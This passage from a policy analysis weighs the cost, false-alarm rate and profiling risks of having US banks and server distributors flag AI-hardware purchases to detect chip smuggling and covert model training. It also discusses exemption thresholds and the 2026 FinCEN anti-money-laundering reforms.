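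The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions and found that in 2017 they spent about $2.4 billion on AML compliance and reviewed 16 million alerts, or $150 per alert. At that rate, reviewing the 2,078 alerts in the earlier example of 100,000 server payments would cost about $312,000. Even if an alert about AI servers took 20 times as much work, the total would be only $6.2 million.

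Delays could cost far more than the reviews. At the rental price used earlier, an H100 rents for $1,800 per 30-day month, which is 5 to 10 per cent of its purchase price. A month's delay to a $5 million order would cost the buyer roughly $240,000 to $510,000 in lost rent. If banks delayed a tenth of the 1,998 honest purchases in the example by a month, the buyers would lose $48 million to $102 million. The real loss would be somewhat smaller, because an idle buyer saves electricity and may be able to use the servers for an extra month later. It would still probably be much larger than the cost of the reviews, so a notice should discourage banks from holding payments while they investigate.

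### Who a crude warning would catch

| Honest buyer | Why it would look suspicious | Likely cost of delay or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| AI start-up | New company that spends its investors' money on servers at once | Loses its place in the queue for chips and spends savings while waiting |
| University laboratory | Biology or medicine doesn't obviously require AI servers | Misses a grant deadline |
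| Reseller | Takes money from one company and ships to another | May have to close if it loses its account |
| Cloud firm in Southeast Asia or the Gulf | Large dollar payments from a transshipment country | Opens a data centre late or buys from a non-American supplier |
| Company whose owner has a Chinese name | Staff confuse ethnicity with control from China | Loses banking services for no good reason |

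Large cloud companies would probably cope because they are profitable customers, and correspondent banks have much more reason to keep handling payments from Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates than from Tonga. Banks would find it easier to drop small resellers in the same countries.

A warning list that includes AI hardware could lead banks to flag people for having Chinese names, even though American chip rules depend on where a company or its parent has its headquarters, not on its owner's ethnicity. Banks may soon have to handle more sensitive information about owners. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a proposal from November 2026 that includes changes related to immigration status. Banks can't tell from an owner's visa where the servers will run. A notice on AI hardware should therefore tell banks to look for a Chinese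 parent company or unexplained money from China, and explicitly tell them not to use names or birthplaces.

Refusals also make detection harder. Rosenberg warned that de-risking pushes payments out of the regulated system. Honest server buyers who lose their accounts might pay through a trading company, as a covert buyer would. In the earlier example, the payer and the declared user didn't match in 5 per cent of flagged honest purchases. If refusals raised that to 15 per cent, the share of alerts remaining after this check that were correct would fall from 37.5 to about 17 per cent.

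### Narrower warnings

A more precise product code would reduce false alerts. The customs code for AI servers also covers ordinary servers, whereas the American export classification 4A090 covers computers containing advanced AI chips. Like the customs code, 4A090 would mainly help banks that already hold trade documents, and only if the seller had described the goods honestly.

FinCEN could also exempt small buyers. The next table shows what hardware a buyer could own under different annual limits, based on the prices in the first section, and how long that hardware would take to reach the draft treaty's training limit.

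| Exempt purchases per year | Hardware | Time to reach the training limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 13–28 H100e | 14–29 months |
| Up to $2 million | 53–113 H100e | 3–7 months |
| Up to $10 million | 267–565 H100e | 3–6 weeks |

An exemption of about $2 million looks like a reasonable compromise. It would spare many laboratories and young companies, though it would also exempt small clusters that would violate the draft treaty. A $10 million exemption would be too high for treaty enforcement but might work for a campaign against large-scale smuggling. Either limit should apply to a customer's total purchases over a year, since a buyer could avoid a per-order limit by splitting the purchase.

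Banks could skip reviews for buyers that BIS has already checked. BIS approves some foreign data centres in advance as "validated end users", which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, as Avellar and Grunewald note. A list of such buyers would help the large cloud firms in the table most. Start-ups would find it harder to qualify. The list would also exempt established cloud companies, which are best able to train a model secretly on chips they already own. It would need to include registration numbers, because otherwise a front company could adopt a name similar to an approved buyer's.

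The median bank in the Bank Policy Institute's survey heard back from law enforcement about only 4 per cent of its SARs. FinCEN could provide better feedback at little cost by telling banks which warning signs had led to real chip smugglers and which had mostly flagged honest resellers. But with so few confirmed cases, detailed feedback might reveal an investigation.

A temporary order would limit the damage if the warning signs turned out to be wrong. FinCEN can require extra reports from businesses in a particular area for up to 180 days at a time. In September 2026, when it renewed its order for money-transfer shops near the Mexican border, it dropped counties in California and Arizona and limited the rest to certain zip codes, Morrison Foerster reports. A similar order could require reports on server payments above $2 million, and FinCEN could publish the share of reports that proved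 useful before deciding whether to renew it. But a patient buyer could wait for it to expire or buy from somewhere else.

### Asking the sellers instead

The law behind these temporary orders also covers non-financial businesses, so FinCEN could send one to server distributors. There are thousands of American banks but only a few major distributors of AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald name TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. A distributor knows that it is selling AI servers, so it doesn't have to infer this from a payment as a bank would.

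Avellar and Grunewald propose that in high-risk cases, sellers carry out stricter checks of the buyer's owners, directors, intended use and data-centre address. Outside auditors would review the checks, and BIS software would compare them with shipment records to find customers the seller failed to check. Avellar and Grunewald rate both the checks and the audits as moderately effective. BIS doesn't yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

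These checks would be expensive for small orders. If one cost $20,000, it would add 0.4 per cent to the cost of a $5 million order but 4 per cent to that of a $500,000 order, which is another reason to exempt small buyers.

Resellers are a bigger problem, because distributors usually sell through them and there are many small ones around the world. Nvidia and the server makers generally aren't liable for what happens after a resale unless they know the reseller plans to divert the chips. A seller also profits from the sale, and in the Supermicro case prosecutors accuse one of the company's founders.

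Banks would therefore still be useful as an independent check on sellers, but with much less to do. The seller could tell its bank who the declared user of each large order is, and the bank could report payments from anyone else that the seller couldn't explain. The bank wouldn't have to judge whether a university needs AI servers. It would still flag some honest leasing deals and would miss a front company that paid from its own account.

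### The American reforms of 2026

In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed AML programme rules that would require banks to direct more resources to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones. Once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators would take major action only over "significant or systemic" failures to run it. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) reports that FinCEN's version would take effect 12 months after it became final, so even a rule finalised in December 2026 wouldn't apply until late 2027.

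In November, FinCEN proposed another rule, this one on vetting customers. The FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits, welcomed it as a way for banks to focus on the greatest threats.

Banks that are less afraid of being punished for small mistakes should file fewer defensive reports and close fewer accounts, which would make a notice on AI hardware less harmful. But the effect may be modest. McGuireWoods' *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) points out that FinCEN's director described a similar enforcement policy in 2014, and banks were still filing more than four million SARs a year nearly a decade later.

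The same change could also give banks less reason to look for covert compute. Secret training projects are probably rare, so a bank that missed one could call it an isolated failure. But the proposal doesn't limit enforcement against banks that fail to set up a proper programme. FinCEN says a bank should not count as having a reasonably designed programme if its own tests show that a new activity is high-risk but it keeps treating that activity as low-risk.

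Much therefore depends on whether the Treasury names AI hardware as a priority. Banks would have to review the government's AML priorities and include them in their risk assessments where appropriate. The law requires the list of priorities to be updated at least every four years, but the April proposal mentions only the June 2021 list, so a new one appears to be overdue. The Treasury could add diverted AI chips under proliferation financing, which is already on the list.

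The reforms allow a narrow priority of this kind, since banks could move staff to it from lower-risk work, but they discourage a long list of vague red flags. The administration wants to reduce compliance costs and has ordered regulators to combat unfair account closures, and FinCEN has just abandoned its plan to collect more data on cross-border payments. A notice issued without a named priority would give banks another reason to refuse customers but little reason to investigate them.
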